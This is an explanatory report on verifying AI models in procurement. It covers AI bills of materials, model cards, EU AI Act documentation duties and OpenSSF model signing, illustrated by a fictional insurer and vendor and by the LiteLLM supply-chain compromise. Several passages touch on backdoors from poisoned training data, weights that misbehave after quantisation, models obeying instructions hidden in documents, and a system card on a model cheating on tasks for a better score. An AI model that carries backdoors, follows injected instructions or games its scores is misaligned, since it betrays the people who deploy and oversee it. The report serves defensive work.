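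*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) describes how SPDX also separates two kinds of licence entry. The "declared" licence is the one the publisher claims, and the "concluded" licence is the one that whoever writes the bill believes applies. If neither is clear, the writer can enter "NoAssertion". The distinction is useful for models because people often copy and republish them under new terms.

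The format matters less than which fields the vendor fills in. The formats also allow custom fields. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) added fields to CycloneDX 1.5 for a hash of the model and the sources of its training data, among others. A customer's software may not recognise such additions, so it is safer for a contract to name the G7 elements it requires than to ask for "an AIBOM in CycloneDX".

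### A worked example

Suppose an insurer buys a model that summarises claims from a fictional vendor, Fernhill. Fernhill made the model by fine-tuning Basalt-8B, another developer's open-weight model, and delivers the weights with a small program that sends each claim to the model. An abridged bill of materials might contain the entries below.

| Entry | What Fernhill wrote | Can the insurer verify it? |
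|---|---|---|
| Model | claims-summary-8b, version 1.2, 24 March 2026 | Partly. The files may carry the same label, but anyone can type a label |
| Weights hash | A SHA-256 value | Yes, by recomputing it from the file |
| Base model | Basalt-8B, with the exact version | Partly, by comparing the weights with the public original |
| Fine-tuning data | 40,000 anonymised claims letters, private, with a hash | No. It rests on Fernhill's word |
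| Base model's training data | Unknown | No. Fernhill did not train the base model |
| Libraries | PyTorch 2.10, LiteLLM 1.82.7 | Yes, by inspecting the delivered program |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Partly. The insurer can read the terms of the base model, but not Fernhill's agreement with the owner of the letters |

The insurer can check the entries about files it now holds. For entries about earlier events, such as the anonymising of the letters, it has to rely on Fernhill's honesty and record-keeping. These include the entries a claims department would care about most. If Fernhill failed to remove the names from the letters, the model might repeat them, and the bill would not show the failure.

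An attacker could replace both the file and the bill, so the insurer should get the bill through a separate channel or check the author's signature on it.

The insurer cannot yet use the hash of the private letters, because it has nothing to compare it with. But the hash commits Fernhill to one particular file. If a dispute arose, an auditor could hash the data Fernhill handed over and check whether it was the same dataset.

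### What happened with LiteLLM

In March 2026, the library versions would have been the most urgent line in the example bill. LiteLLM is a Python library that lets a program send requests to many vendors' models through one interface, so it often has access to the keys for those services, which makes it attractive to thieves.

Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that on 24 March a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to the package index PyPI. Both contained a program for stealing passwords and keys. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy, a security scanner that the attackers had compromised earlier. The malicious versions used the library's real name, and their version numbers looked normal.

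The versions were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates*. Daniel Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in that time (Willison, *LiteLLM Hack*, 2026). In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen material that included victims' data and connected it with 2,488 corporate domains (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026).

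An organisation with good inventories could have found out quickly whether it was exposed:

1. A public advisory appears. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2*, from a database of software vulnerabilities, gives the package as `pkg:pypi/litellm` and the affected versions as 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.
2. The organisation's software searches all its SBOMs for that package URL.
3. It compares the version in each match with the two in the advisory. The insurer's bill for the claims model has 1.82.7, so it matches.
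4. Staff isolate the machines that ran the program, then replace every password and key those machines could reach. Removing the package is not enough, because the thieves may already have the keys.

Without an inventory, staff would have to search each machine or wait for every vendor to answer an email. The search also has to cover indirect dependencies. Hnyk found 2,337 other packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them allowed the malicious versions to be installed. A company could have installed LiteLLM without anyone there having heard of it. An SBOM that listed only direct dependencies, as the 2021 list allowed, could have missed it.

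Still, a bill of materials can miss an earlier compromise. Suppose a developer installed version 1.82.8 on a laptop that morning and updated it in the afternoon. A bill generated in the evening would list a clean version, even though the keys had already been stolen. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*, version 1.82.8 ran its hidden code whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Organisations need to keep old bills and installation logs, but many never make SBOMs for test machines.

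Vague version labels can also make an inventory less useful. Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026 and released a malicious version 1.107.0. This time they also reached its packages for Docker, a system for distributing programs with everything they need to run. For about two and a half hours, according to Help Net Security, customers who requested the version labelled "latest" or "main-stable" received the malicious one. A customer whose inventory recorded only "latest" could not have used it to determine whether they were exposed. Recording the hash would have made this possible, particularly if the project publishes hashes of releases it has checked, as LiteLLM did in its *Security Update* (2026) after the March attack.

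An SBOM would not have prevented the theft in either case. A bill listing the bad version would have shown nothing wrong until somebody discovered the malware and wrote the advisory.

### How complete are real bills?

Few vendors deliver AIBOMs yet, so researchers have mostly studied ones they generated themselves from public information. The largest study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026), covers the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, out of 2,942,466 model records on Hugging Face. For each model, OWASP's free generator read the public page and files, wrote a bill in CycloneDX and scored its completeness out of 100.

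The average score was 54.31, and no model scored above 68.7. The basic format fields were always present, which raised every bill's score, but the information specific to AI was much less complete.

| Information | Share of the 97,940 bills that had it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training or other datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Link to a research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
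| A description with real content | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Nearly every bill had an entry in the description field, but only 211 had more than placeholder text. A buyer who checks only that each field is filled in would miss the placeholders.

Some of the low figures probably reflect the generator's limits as much as gaps in what publishers document. Many model cards discuss intended use, so it seems unlikely that none of the almost 98,000 models had any information on it. The generator may have failed to find it, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that limits in its extraction could affect which fields appear. The study is better evidence of what a customer gets by running this generator than of what publishers know about their models.

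The score is also weak evidence of security. The fields that Erfan and colleagues report do not include a hash of the weights. Because the generator works from the publisher's own page, the fake Privacy Filter, with its copied model card, would probably have scored about as well as OpenAI's original.

A vendor can do better because it has its own records. Pepe and colleagues built a tool that collects settings and test results from the system a developer uses to manage training, then uses a language model to write the descriptive entries from the code and documents. They tried it on eight open-source projects and rated 91% of the 124 generated fields as perfect or good, though the sample is small and they graded their own tool. The tool handled the factual settings well, but the language model sometimes invented details in the descriptions. The limitations field was difficult to fill in because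 the project files often did not contain the information.

The ordinary software section of a bill also has errors. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares three popular SBOM generators, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on the same JavaScript and Rust projects. The tools produced substantially different lists of the libraries used. The lists differed more when a project had no lockfile, a file that records the exact version of every library, and some SBOMs were then empty. None of the tools ever filled in the supplier. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports accuracy below 20% for supplier and licence entries in every tool it covers.

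These results weaken the case for the most convenient use of an SBOM, which is to conclude that a new flaw doesn't affect a product because the vulnerable library isn't listed. Finding the library on the list is a good reason to act, but its absence is much weaker evidence unless the customer knows which tool made the list and whether it had a lockfile to read. A customer who receives the program itself can run a second generator and investigate any differences.

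### Objections to relying on the list

The G7 document states that its elements are not mandatory and create no legal requirements, though some countries may demand similar information under their own laws. A buyer can make the elements binding by writing them into the contract. But a vendor could meet several of them, including the training properties, by linking to existing documentation, which may be a web page it can later rewrite. It would be sensible for the buyer to ask for a dated copy.

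The treatment of hashes is a more serious weakness. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells whoever compiles the bill to mark the hash as unknown if they have no access to the model files. This is reasonable for an outside firm listing a hosted model it cannot download, but the company that trained or runs the model has the files and so has little excuse. A buyer can apply CISA's distinction and ask whether the vendor is unable or unwilling to supply the hash. For an open-weight model, the customer has no good reason to accept "unknown", because it can compute the hash itself and ask the vendor to confirm it.

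None of the 50 elements requires a build attestation either. The author's signature on the bill does not show that the training or build happened as described, and a vendor can sign an inaccurate account in good faith. In the October attack on LiteLLM, according to Help Net Security, the build records for the bad Docker package gave its source as "Berri-AI/litellm", one hyphen away from the real "BerriAI/litellm". An ordinary inventory of names and versions would not show this difference. Researchers have built systems that produce a signed bill during training, such as *AIBoMGen* (2026), but the G7 does not ask vendors to use one.

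The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group writes that an AI bill of materials "by itself is not sufficient" to make the supply chain more secure, and that users have to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories. This worked for LiteLLM because it is a conventional package, with version numbers and entries in public databases.

Matching components against known vulnerabilities works badly for model weights. The main catalogue of security flaws, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), developed around software products, and a scanner can only match a flaw that somebody has found, described and tied to an identifiable version. A backdoor in a model's weights may meet none of these conditions. Radanliev and colleagues describe a trend towards matching vulnerabilities to AI-specific components, but their examples are frameworks, runtime libraries and the software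 that drives AI chips, all of which are ordinary code.

The bill can still help if someone exposes a bad model without giving the flaw an official number. A customer can search its inventory for the bad file's hash to find exact copies. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash, so the customer also has to search the descriptions for products built on that model. That second search works only if each vendor recorded its base model accurately.

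## How much is a model card worth as evidence?

A buyer is more likely to find a model card than any other document about a model. The card describes how the developer made the model, what it is for and how well it works, while a bill of materials lists the model's parts. A buyer can use the card to judge whether the model suits a task, and a frank card can give good reasons to refuse the model access. The card is weak evidence that a particular set of files is genuine or safe, because developers write their own cards and the usual format does not tie the text to the files.

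### From two pages to a system card

The format comes from Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They were worried about models that did well on average but failed particular groups of people, such as commercial face-recognition systems that made more errors on darker-skinned women. They proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages, in nine sections:

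1. Model details, including the developer, date, version and licence
2. Intended use, including uses the developer advises against
3. Factors that might affect performance, such as a person's age or the lighting
4. Metrics, meaning how the developer measured performance
5. Evaluation data
6. Training data
7. Results, broken down by the factors in section 3
8. Ethical considerations
9. Caveats and recommendations

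"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for a classifier that scores online comments for rudeness, and the card compares versions 1 and 5. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 treated those comments more fairly. A buyer who read the results for version 5 but installed version 1 would have had a model that handled such comments much worse than expected.

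Mitchell and colleagues were not writing about security. They suggested no section for attacks on the model, no hash and no separate entry for any earlier model used to build it. Their other sample card, for a smile detector, mentions that its developers started from a network trained for face recognition but does not name the network. They also accepted that a company might keep its training data private.

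Large developers now publish much longer documents, often called *system cards*, which cover a model together with the safeguards around it. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documentation of five leading models released in 2025. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 included attacks staged by several outside organisations, cybersecurity stress tests and checks for deception. Anthropic's documentation for Claude 4.5 covered the risks of letting the model act on its own and its tendency to cheat on tasks to earn a better score. Such information is closer to what someone granting access needs to know. But a customer who uses the same model through another company's product may not get the safeguards the developer tested.

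### The entries that matter for access

A buyer deciding whether to give a model access to sensitive systems can skip much of a long model card. Six kinds of entry matter most, and the examples here are for the insurer considering Fernhill's claims model.

| Entry | What a useful one contains | How it might affect the insurer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and lineage | The name and exact version of each earlier model | A flaw or a banned developer further up the line could rule the model out |
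| Training data | Sources, dates, and any personal information | The model might repeat details from real claims letters |
| Security tests | The attacks tried, how often they worked, and who ran them | A model that obeys instructions hidden in documents should not have tools |
| Known failures | The conditions in which the model goes wrong | Staff may have to check every summary of a handwritten note |
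| Intended and excluded uses | The tasks and users the developer had in mind | An exclusion for medical matters would keep it away from injury claims |
| Version and date | An exact label for the model described | The test results may not apply to the files Fernhill delivered |

The insurer can reasonably trust the weaknesses Fernhill reports more than the strengths, because Fernhill gains from reporting a high accuracy score but has little reason to invent a flaw in its own product. If Fernhill warns in the model card that the model confuses the two drivers in a collision, the insurer can act on that without further proof.

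### How fully developers fill them in

The best-known early study, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined 74,970 model repositories that were on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, but those accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the cards for keywords and found a filled-in training section in 74.3%, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section and 47% had an evaluation section.

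A filled-in section could still contain little information. Liang and colleagues found that only 26.9% of the evaluation sections discussed actual results. Among the 100 most popular models, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is not for production use. Such a general disclaimer protects the developer but gives a buyer no information about how the model fails.

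Those cards are four years old. Later studies have used different methods, so their percentages don't form a trend. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which 14% disclosed their training datasets. Erfan and colleagues studied almost 98,000 models in 2026, and the bill-of-materials generator filled in 19.5% of the model-card fields on average, and never more than half. Mamirov and colleagues read 100 cards and found that about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, though often superficially.

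Some of the gaps may come from the way researchers look for information. The 100 cards used 947 different section names, and instructions for using a model appeared under 97 of them. A program that searches for standard headings will miss much of what developers wrote. Buyers who want to compare several models automatically will have the same problem.

The largest companies do not reliably disclose more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information, in model cards or elsewhere. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was 58 a year earlier, but the researchers kept only nine of the 100 questions the same and made several others stricter, so the fall probably overstates any real decline.

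The companies scored lowest on the entries a buyer most needs. They averaged 9.2 points out of 34 for what went into building the model, including the training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI got at most three of those points, and Mistral and Midjourney got none. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) names six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, that scored zero for basic information about the model, such as which earlier models it derives from.

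None of the 13 adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score highly without being any better at the task, so this omission makes the test results that companies publish weaker evidence.

Companies that publish their models' weights varied widely in how much else they disclosed. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored higher than those that sell to consumers, perhaps because their customers ask for this information. The index covers the flagship models of May 2025, and documentation for newer models may differ.

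A total score can mislead a buyer. Mamirov and colleagues rate xAI at around 80%, far above its 14 points in the index. They had three language models grade public documents, and gave 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks but only 1% to naming the models a model depends on. The two teams may also have looked at different xAI models. A buyer who cares about lineage should check the entry on model dependencies and ignore the total.

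### Why a card is only a claim

Even a complete card may be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and doubted that any standard format could soon prevent misleading cards. *AIBoMGen* describes the cards on Hugging Face as "self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence".

Someone other than the developer may have written a model card. To test whether better cards attract users, Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. A Hugging Face employee wrote the cards, each of which ran to almost 600 words and took about 40 minutes. Downloads then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models, although the 42 models had not changed. Software can now do much of this writing. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes using a language model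 to draft the sections from a model's research paper and files. A long, well-organised card is therefore now only weak evidence that the developer was careful.

Anyone can also copy a card to a different model, as the publisher of the fake Privacy Filter did. Nothing in the text will look wrong, because every sentence was true of the original model.

Even an honest developer's model card may describe a different version of the model. According to Mamirov and colleagues, developers rarely update their documentation after major changes to a model. People also often republish open-weight models in *quantised* form, with the weights rounded to less precise numbers so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The rounding can change how the model behaves, but the copy may still carry the original's card and test results. The vendor of a hosted model can also replace the model behind a product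 name and leave the old card online.

### What makes a card stronger

A developer can tie a model card to a specific version of a model by listing the hashes of the card and every model file in one signed record. If someone attaches the card to other weights, their hashes won't match those in the record. Each new version of the model needs a new record.

A signed card can still name the wrong base model. *AIBoMGen* has the training platform, rather than the developer, record the datasets, settings and results during training and sign the record. In the paper's own tests, the system detected every kind of unauthorised change to the files. But it is only a prototype that handles a few classification and regression tasks, so a buyer cannot expect such a record for a large language model.

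Claims about a model's behaviour are more convincing if outsiders have checked them. Wan and colleagues found that developers publish many test results but often leave out the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests, and that only some give outside evaluators access before release. If a model card mentions an outside evaluation, the buyer should ask for the evaluator's own report, because the developer's summary may leave out the least flattering results. The report should state which version was tested, who paid for the work and whether the developer could block publication.

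The buyer can also make the vendor legally responsible for the statements in its model card. If Fernhill states in its card that it anonymised the claims letters, the insurer can copy that sentence into the contract as a warranty, a promise that lets the insurer seek damages if it proves false. A warranty from a small company with few assets may be worth little, and no payment will undo a leak of medical details. Asking for one is still useful, because a vendor that has never checked a statement may withdraw it. This won't work for most free models on public hubs, since their publishers usually accept no liability.

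### What EU law obliges developers to tell customers

The EU's AI Act legally requires some of this for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Under the text reproduced in *Article 53 obligations for providers of general purpose AI models*, the developer must give those companies enough information to have "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to meet their own duties under the Act. The developer must also publish a summary of the content used for training. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the rules become enforceable in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for existing ones.

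The Act leaves much of the detail open. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills it in with a Model Documentation Form, which shows who should receive each entry. Downstream firms (companies that build the model into their own AI systems) should get their entries without having to ask.

| Entry in the form | Downstream firms | EU or national authorities, on request |
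|---|---|---|
| Model name and versions | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier general-purpose models it was adapted from | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or prohibited uses | Yes | Yes |
| Broad types of training data, such as web pages or user data | Yes | Yes |
| Software and hardware needed to run it | Yes | No |
| Evidence of authenticity, such as a hash | No | Yes |
| Training process and the reasons for its design | No | Yes |

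The entry on authenticity is the strangest, because a hash is most useful to the firm about to load the files, but the form requires developers to give it only to the authorities, and only "where available". The code encourages developers to consider making their documentation public, so they are free to share the hash, and a buyer should ask for it. The entry on training data is little more than tick boxes, and a developer can complete it without naming any datasets.

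The form has no entry for security tests or known failures. A downstream firm can request more information if it needs it to understand the model's limitations, and the developer should answer within 14 days except in unusual circumstances. This would seem to cover weakness against hidden instructions. But the developer may withhold trade secrets, and the recipient must protect any confidential information. If Fernhill learned something about Basalt-8B this way, it might not be free to tell the insurer.

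The code is voluntary, though the European Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not listed, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. These companies have to meet the Act's requirements by other means, so a buyer can't assume they will use the form.

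Several gaps remain for the insurer. Models under a free and open-source licence are mostly exempt, unless they are powerful enough for the Act to treat them as a systemic risk. A company that modifies someone else's model has to document only its own modification, so Fernhill need not account for how Basalt-8B was trained, even if the Act treats Fernhill as a developer. An insurer that buys a finished claims assistant instead of building one is probably not a downstream firm, so it would have to get the information from the vendor, under whatever contract the two agree.

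## What does a signature on the weights prove?

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key or login approved an exact set of files. Customers can check this on their own computers, but they have to take most of a model card on trust. The signature does not show that the model is safe or that its developer trained it as described. It also does little for a customer who doesn't know whose signature to expect.

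### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) worked with Google, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer on an open format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced the first stable version of the software on 4 April 2025. The format's specification followed on 25 June. To sign a model, the software takes four steps:

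1. It computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a *manifest*.
3. It signs the manifest, so that one signature covers all the files.
4. It packs the manifest, the signature and the material needed to check them into a single file called a Sigstore bundle. Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software, and OMS borrows its file format.

The publisher then puts the bundle, usually named `model.sig`, beside the model. Because the signature is separate from the model, nobody has to alter or repackage the model files to sign or check them (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

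To check a model, the customer's software first validates the signature on the manifest. It then recomputes each file's hash and compares it with the hash listed in the manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats the signature as valid only if every file matches.

Signing each file separately would be weaker. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that someone could then combine signed files from different releases. For example, last year's tokenizer and this year's weights would each pass the check, although the developer never meant them to work together.

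Checking takes little time for most models. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, timed the software on a powerful server. It hashed and signed a 48-gigabyte model in about two seconds and Llama 3.1 405B, at nearly 2,300 gigabytes, in about 32 minutes. Reading and hashing the files took almost all of those 32 minutes.

Customers can also save time by hashing the files as they arrive. Kliukovkin (2026) found in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that this added less than 0.1% to the download time for 140 gigabytes, while hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added 53%.

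### Keys and logins

OMS lets the publisher choose how to sign. The choice affects what the customer must know in advance and what an attacker would have to steal.

| Method | What the customer needs in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bare key | The vendor's public key | The vendor has to guard the secret key for as long as it is in use |
| Self-signed certificate | A trusted copy of the certificate | Anyone can make one in any name |
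| Certificate from a recognised authority | The authority's certificate and the signer's name | A thief can use a stolen key until someone notices |
| Sigstore login | The signer's account and the login service behind it | Anyone who gets into the account can sign |

A vendor that keeps a long-term key can store it in a hardware device, which *model-signing 1.1.1*, a release of the OpenSSF software, supports.

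Signing with a login avoids long-term keys altogether. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe the usual procedure:

1. The publisher logs in through a service such as Google or Microsoft and receives a token, a short digital proof of the login.
2. The signing software creates a pair of keys for this one occasion.
3. It sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio issues a certificate that links the key to the login and typically expires after about 10 minutes.
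4. The software signs the manifest with the secret key, which it will not need again.
5. It sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change or delete old ones. Rekor returns a proof that the entry is in the log.
6. The publisher releases the model with a bundle containing the signature, certificate and proof.

The proof relies on a tree of hashes. Rekor hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash represents the whole log. The proof contains only the neighbouring hashes along the path from one entry to the top, which is about 20 hashes for a log of a million entries. With these, the customer can recompute the top hash and confirm that the entry belongs to the log. If someone altered an old entry, the top hash would change.

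The log entry also records the time of signing. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a customer can therefore check the signature years later, even though the certificate was valid for only a few minutes.

The log is also meant to expose misuse. A publisher can search it for signatures made in its name and investigate any it does not recognise. The idea comes from a similar log for website certificates, created after the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a certificate issuer. Neither log prevents false entries, and the publisher will discover one only if somebody monitors the log.

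### A three-file example

The fictional vendor Fernhill signs its claims model and delivers it to the insurer as three files. The weights are in safetensors, a file format that cannot carry code. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in Fernhill's manifest | Hash the insurer computes |
|---|---|---|
| `config.json` | 41c7…e09b | 41c7…e09b |
| `model.safetensors` | b85d…3f12 | b85d…3f12 |
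| `tokenizer.json` | 7a20…c6d4 | e93f…185a |

Suppose someone changes one digit in a model's tokenizer file, so the model receives the wrong number for one piece of text. The file stays the same size and opens normally, but its hash changes. Verification therefore fails if the signature covers the tokenizer, whereas a signature on the weights alone would still verify.

Red Hat got a similar result with a real model. It signed IBM's Granite 3.2 2B, deleted the configuration file and ran the check again. The check failed with the error "Signature mismatch".

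The attacker could try to hide the change to Fernhill's tokenizer by altering the manifest as well.

| What the attacker does | Do the files match the manifest? | Is the signature valid? | Did Fernhill sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the tokenizer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Also puts the new hash in the manifest | Yes | No | No |
| Also signs the new manifest from the attacker's own account | Yes | Yes | No |

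In the last row, the files match and the signature is valid. Only the name of the signer is wrong.

### Fixing the expected signer

Anyone can open an account and sign a model, so a customer who accepts any valid signature has little protection against an impostor. Whoever published the fake Privacy Filter could have signed it too. CoSAI therefore tells customers to check the signer's identity against their own policy before they check the files.

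To verify a Sigstore signature, the OMS software requires the customer to enter both the expected account and the login service that authenticates it. For its Granite models, IBM gives the account as `Granite.Preview@ibm.com` and names its own login service. The service matters because another one might have weaker checks on who can claim that address. IBM still describes model signing as experimental.

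The insurer should get these details from its contract with Fernhill or from a known contact there, not from the download page, which an attacker may control. A "signed" badge on a hub has a similar weakness, because the customer relies on the hub to have checked the right identity.

### Who signs models?

NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that since March 2025 it has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and calls itself the first major model hub to do this. Some of those models come from other developers, such as the copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 that NVIDIA uses to illustrate its "Signed" badge. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the copy, but to check whether it matches Meta's release, a customer would have to compare it with Meta's files.

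OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype for automatic signing on Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets. The hub signs each model during upload under the uploader's identity and displays the result, so publishers don't have to learn a new tool. However, a hub that both signs for its users and confirms their identities becomes a more valuable target, because an attacker who controlled it might be able to sign models as any user. And if the hub lets strangers re-register abandoned account names, as Hugging Face did in Unit 42's research, a signature that identifies only the account may not reveal the new owner.

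Hugging Face has long let publishers sign *commits*, the individual changes they make to a repository. A signed commit protects that change but not necessarily the whole model, since unsigned changes may come before or after it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) examined 2.02 million commits to about 100,000 models there in 2023. Publishers had signed only about 1,240, or roughly one in 1,600, and only 296 of those signatures were valid. The paper could not determine why the others failed because Hugging Face does not publish the keys needed to investigate.

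There appears to be no newer count for Hugging Face, and no published count of public models with an OMS signature. The 2023 figures predate OMS, so they may understate signing today.

Commit signing is much more common in ordinary software. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) finds signatures on 17.59% of nearly 5.87 billion commits in a collection of open-source code.

Schorlemmer and colleagues found that a hub's rules had much more influence than news of attacks on whether publishers signed their packages. Maven Central, the main public source of Java packages, requires signatures, and 97.1% of its files had one in 2023. Docker Hub offered a dedicated signing tool but left signing optional, and only 1% of its packages were signed, though all those signatures were valid. The SolarWinds attack had no discernible effect on signing at the hubs studied. If model hubs follow the same pattern, most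 publishers will not sign until a hub requires it or does it for them.

A missing signature on a free public model isn't suspicious for now, because hardly anyone signs. But a buyer can expect a paid vendor to sign its releases or explain why it won't, since signing software is free and the work takes minutes.

### Changes made before signing

As NCSC New Zealand's warning about hashes implies, a signature protects the files only after someone signs them. If poisoned data gave a model a backdoor during training, the developer's signature on the finished files would still be valid and would pass the insurer's check.

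An insider who alters the stored weights between training and release can also escape notice if the developer signs only at release. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so its signatures would not reveal such a change. Google (2025) acknowledges that signing gives users the promised assurance only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

If the training system signs the weights as soon as it saves them and the publisher signs them again at release, anyone can compare the hashes in the two manifests to check whether the weights changed in between. To cover the training itself, the developer needs a build attestation, which can use the same signed format to record how the model was produced. To find out how the model behaves, the customer has to test it.

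### Converted copies

Many people run quantised copies of a model instead of the files its developer signed. Quantising changes the weights, so the copy's hash cannot match the original manifest. Users cannot tell from the mismatch whether the person who converted the model also added a backdoor.

When whoever made a converted copy of the weights signs it, the signature proves only who made the copy. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest converter can sign an altered copy as easily as an honest one can sign a faithful copy. To show that the copy came from the original, someone else has to repeat the conversion and get exactly the same file.

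Liu and Tsai studied 198 of the 200 most downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion with certainty. All of them lacked a full description of how the conversion software was built, including the compiler and the type of processor.

These details matter because computers can round numbers slightly differently. Liu and Tsai gave the same model and settings to two machines and got different files in three of the four formats they tried. Changing a single compiler setting made the files match in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality in the one model they checked for this.

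They also tried to recreate eight files that one publisher released. With the information in the model cards, they matched only one. After adding the compiler setting and the missing details of how the publisher rounded each part of the model, they matched seven on one common type of processor. This is a small sample from one publisher, but it suggests that a little more record-keeping would make it possible to check many copies.

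Liu and Tsai propose that whoever converts a model sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion: the hash of the original weights, the settings, any calibration data, the tokenizer and template, and the exact software build. The software uses calibration data to determine how to round the weights. The converter has to supply the calibration file they used, because when Liu and Tsai tried to regenerate one from the same source text, the result was slightly different and changed the finished model.

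Until converters publish such manifests, a cautious customer can download the signed original, convert it and sign the result for internal use. This should often be possible, since the source weights and any calibration data were available for up to 148 of the 198 repositories. With a paid vendor, asking for a signed quantised version is easier.

Researchers have also shown that someone can prepare weights that seem harmless in their original form but misbehave after a conversion that nobody has tampered with. Repeating the conversion will not expose the problem, because it produces the same faulty weights. Customers should therefore test the exact version they plan to run, even if the original has passed.

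Fine-tuning breaks the link to the original signature in the same way. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that every such change requires new hashes and a new signature. Fernhill should verify Basalt-8B before using it, then sign its own model together with a record of the exact Basalt version. The insurer would still rely on Fernhill's word that its model started from that version, but could hold Fernhill to a precise claim.

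### Files outside the manifest

According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers commonly sign the weights or a packaged program but leave templates and other supporting files unsigned. An attacker can change the unsigned files without invalidating the signature. The paper recommends signing the whole release and checking all of it when the model runs.

OMS can cover the entire folder, but customers can tell the software to ignore particular files. IBM's instructions reasonably exclude two items that the version-control system uses for its records. A longer list of exclusions could leave a malicious script unchecked. The customer should check that the manifest includes the configuration, tokenizer, chat template and any loading code, and reject unlisted files. Runtime libraries usually arrive separately, so they need their own signatures and an SBOM.

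Someone could also change a file after its signature is checked. CoSAI recommends verifying the model straight after download and, ideally, again just before loading it. Storing the checked files where other programs can only read them reduces the risk of tampering in between.

### Stolen logins and old versions

An attacker who gets into a publisher's account can produce a valid signature. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite 2023 research that found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, some of which could have let an attacker upload models under another publisher's name. If a hub signed uploads automatically, a stolen token might be enough to get a malicious model both uploaded and signed.

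Publishers can limit who can sign, protect those accounts with strong logins and monitor the public log for signatures they did not make. A buyer can ask whether the publisher does this and how quickly it would report a false signature. A buyer that accepts only files whose hashes it has already approved would also reject a new release from someone who stole a signing account, even if the signature is valid.

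Kliukovkin notes that if a customer checks only the signer, an attacker who controls the storage can substitute an earlier release with a known flaw, or a different model from the same vendor. Both have genuine signatures. To prevent this, the customer's policy should name the model and version as well as the signer.

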